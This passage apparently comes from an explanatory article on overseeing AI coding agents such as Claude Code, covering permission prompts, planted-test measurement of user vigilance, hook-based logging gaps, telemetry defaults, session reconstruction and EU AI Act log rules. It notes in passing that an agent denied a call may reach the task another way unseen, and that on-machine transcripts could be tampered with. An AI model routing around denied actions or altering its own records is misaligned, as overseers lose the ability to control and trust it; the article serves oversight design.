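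Length is also a problem, because the harmful part of a long command can be at the end. In a change dated 30 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) stopped users from approving a call in the list of recently blocked calls if they can't read all of it, even if this is only because the terminal window is too short. This sensible rule would be useful for every approval.

Users also can't infer from the absence of a prompt that nothing happened, or that what happened was harmless. In the `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code normally lets file edits through without asking. Since version 2.1.160, it asks before writing files that can run code, such as shell startup files (Anthropic, 2026). But since a change on 9 November, tool calls made by *mods*, plugins whose code runs inside Claude Code, no longer raise a prompt, even if the user's own rules require one. Rules that forbid a call still apply, as does an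 organisation's policy.

In auto mode, a classifier replaces most prompts. Until 3 November, the main view showed nothing when the classifier failed to return an answer for a subagent's tool call. Anthropic has since added a notice.

### Do people catch bad actions?

Some users do refuse or interrupt agents when they have the right details. In an interview with Willison, Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, recalled that when the product launched she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and frequently said no. She said her refusals were often about whether Claude had checked a particular file. The users in the file-name dispute interrupted Claude for similar reasons.

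These are experts describing their own habits. Their accounts show that a careful reader can catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but not how often a typical user approves a harmful command after two hours of approving harmless ones.

A measured approval rate wouldn't settle this either. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them harmful, and the user approves 95. The approval rate is 95% whether the user refused exactly the five harmful requests, which would be perfect oversight, or refused five harmless ones and approved all the harmful ones.

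A company could test how well its users supervise an agent by planting requests that a careful person should refuse. With the users' consent, it could have them supervise the agent in a disposable copy of a project and add 40 bad commands for them to review, such as one that deletes a folder unrelated to the task. If the users refused 30 of the 40 and 2% of the ordinary requests, they would have caught three quarters of the bad commands with few false alarms. The company could then double the number of ordinary requests and check whether users caught fewer of the bad commands.

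Operators can't easily count how often users refuse Claude Code's tool calls. Anthropic notes that the `PermissionDenied` event fires only when auto mode denies a call, so counting those events would miss every refusal by a user. `PermissionRequest` fires when Claude Code is about to ask for permission, but its input lacks the identifier that other tool events have, so a script would have to match requests to later events by the tool's name and arguments.

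Prompts also interrupt work, and developers adjust them quickly. On 3 November, Anthropic made Claude Code ask before a web or shell call sent the user's account email address to the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check to one kind of shell command and made Claude Code refuse that kind without asking, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop to wait for an answer.

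### Show everything, or a selection?

The argument for showing everything is that nobody can know in advance which details will matter. A summary can also introduce errors, as with the mislabelled `find -delete`. And a person can only interrupt an agent in time if the relevant details appear while the agent is working.

The argument for showing users only a selection of the output is that their attention is limited. Suppose a session makes 300 tool calls, each with 40 lines of output. Someone who reads 50 lines a minute would need four hours to read all 12,000 lines. If each call were shown as one line with the command or path in it, the same person would need six minutes. If the screen showed the full output, users would in practice read very little of it, and the developer with the screen reader couldn't use it at all.

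The evidence from the dispute favours showing users only part of the agent's activity, but more than a count of files. The users who caught mistakes did so from file names and single sentences of reasoning, without needing the files' contents. A good default would probably show in full every command that writes, deletes or sends something, name the files the agent reads, and collapse the rest. The harness would still save everything, because investigators may need details that the default display hides.

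This still relies on the harness to recognise which commands write or delete, and Claude Code misclassified `find -delete`. When the harness can't classify a command confidently, it should show the command itself.

### When nobody is watching the screen

When Claude Code runs non-interactively, for example as a nightly job that updates a project's dependencies, there may be nobody to answer a permission prompt. An application built on the Agent SDK can receive the request and show it to a person in its own interface. In sessions that can't show a prompt, such as background subagents in a non-interactive run, Claude Code runs any `PermissionRequest` hooks and denies the call if none of them returns a decision.

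Since 6 November 2026, operators have been able to choose similar behaviour for terminal sessions. Anthropic explains that with the `denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting, a call that would have waited for a person's decision fails, and the agent carries on. The person therefore has to make those decisions beforehand by writing rules. The agent may also find another way to do the task, and someone who reads only its final message might not learn that a call was denied.

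A `PreToolUse` hook can also pause the run by returning `defer`, which ends the turn and leaves the tool call pending until an application resumes the session with an answer. A person could then approve a deployment the next morning, for example. This works only if Claude makes a single tool call in that turn. Otherwise, Claude Code issues a warning, ignores the `defer`, and handles the call through the normal permission process. An operator who needs to be sure the call is stopped can have the hook deny it instead.

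Requests can also be lost when an interface has no way to display them. Until the end of October 2026, if an MCP server sent a form for the user of a cloud session to fill in, Claude Code cancelled the request without showing it to the user. Anthropic has now added a card for these forms and another for links that a server sends for the user to open.

Without a live observer, the logs have to be good, and simple ones have gaps. The hook in the first section that appends every successful shell command to a file runs on `PostToolUse`. It would miss three kinds of command:

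- Commands that fail don't trigger `PostToolUse`, although a command can delete half a folder before it fails.
- Shell commands that Claude starts through its `Monitor` tool don't trigger a `PostToolUse` hook that matches only `Bash`.
- On Windows, Claude may use PowerShell, which is a separate tool with its own name.

A more complete log would record each call twice, before it runs and after it succeeds or fails. Comparing the two entries would also reveal rewrites such as the `/tmp/sandbox` substitution in the earlier example. Matching hooks run in parallel, so a logging hook on `PreToolUse` should receive the command as Claude wrote it, whereas the hook that runs afterwards receives the arguments sent to the tool.

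Subagent logs can now miss a subagent's report. Since version 2.1.271, a subagent in auto mode can deliver its report through a special tool, `SubagentHandback`. A hook that saves each subagent's last message would then save only a closing remark, or nothing. To capture the report, the operator also has to record the input to that tool.

*GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with these duties built in. The harness runs agents that write and test software for mobile networks, sometimes on real radios. Its hooks write event logs outside the model's context, so the logs don't take up that context or depend on the model's account of events. The hooks also record where every change came from and enforce safety checks before an agent touches critical equipment. The main results measure whether the network features worked, not whether people found mistakes faster with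 these logs.

### What telemetry records by default

Telemetry is valuable because it usually goes to a system that the agent can't edit, but it may contain little of what the agent did. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for monitoring data. As of late 2025, its conventions for generative AI, which were still in development, covered the type of operation, the model and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process). They made it optional to record the instructions, the messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls, because this content can be sensitive and very large.

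An operator who accepts such defaults might learn that an agent ran a shell tool at 14:02 for four seconds, but not which command it ran. The operator could notice an agent making 500 calls instead of 20, but couldn't tell whether one of those calls deleted a database.

Recording the content is risky because the monitoring system would hold customers' details, passwords that appeared in command output, and anything a hook had removed from the model's copy. The operator would need to restrict who can read the records, and perhaps record arguments but not results.

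Anthropic says Claude Code starts every program without the environment variables that configure OpenTelemetry's exporters. A company's test program that relies on those variables would send its data when a developer runs it but might send nothing when the agent does. Releasebot lists a setting, off by default, that adds the computer's name to the telemetry.

Reported hook counts can change without any change in the agent's behaviour. Since 9 November, Claude Code has left two of its built-in hooks out of the totals it reports after shell commands in non-interactive sessions. A team that watches for missing policy hooks could mistake the lower total for a failure and investigate it.

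### Reconstructing a session afterwards

Someone who investigates an incident weeks later needs records that still exist and that the agent couldn't have altered. The transcript is the most detailed record, but Claude Code stores it on the machine where the agent works. Version 2.1.205 added a rule to auto mode that blocks tampering with transcript files. This helps, but a copy on another machine would be safer because its protection wouldn't depend on checking each command.

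The investigator also has to collect every part of the session's record. The main transcript doesn't contain the subagents' full work, so copying only that file could miss most of a session in which the main agent delegated heavily. The investigator also needs the debug log, because many hook outputs are recorded nowhere else. On 6 November, Anthropic stopped uploading this log at the end of sessions on self-hosted runners, which are a company's own machines for running Claude Code sessions. A failed session's log now stays on the runner, unless the company has set the runner to delete it.

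None of these records replaces the request sent to the model, which an operator normally has to arrange to save before anything goes wrong.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on logs and oversight, but they cover only *high-risk* systems. These are either systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and some policing, or AI that is a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. An agent that repairs a web shop's code would normally not be high-risk, but the same agent and harness probably would be if a company used them to rank job applications.

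Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and follow its operation. For most systems the Act doesn't list the fields to record, so it doesn't plainly require a copy of every request to the model. For remote biometric identification, the Act sets a minimum list that includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

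Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A permission prompt that users approve without reading would meet the oversight requirement poorly, even though a person formally made each decision.

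Neither article applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Articles 19 and 26 will require developers and deployers covered by these rules to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Claude Code deletes saved sessions after 30 days by default, so a company that relied on transcripts as its logs would have to change that setting or copy the files elsewhere.
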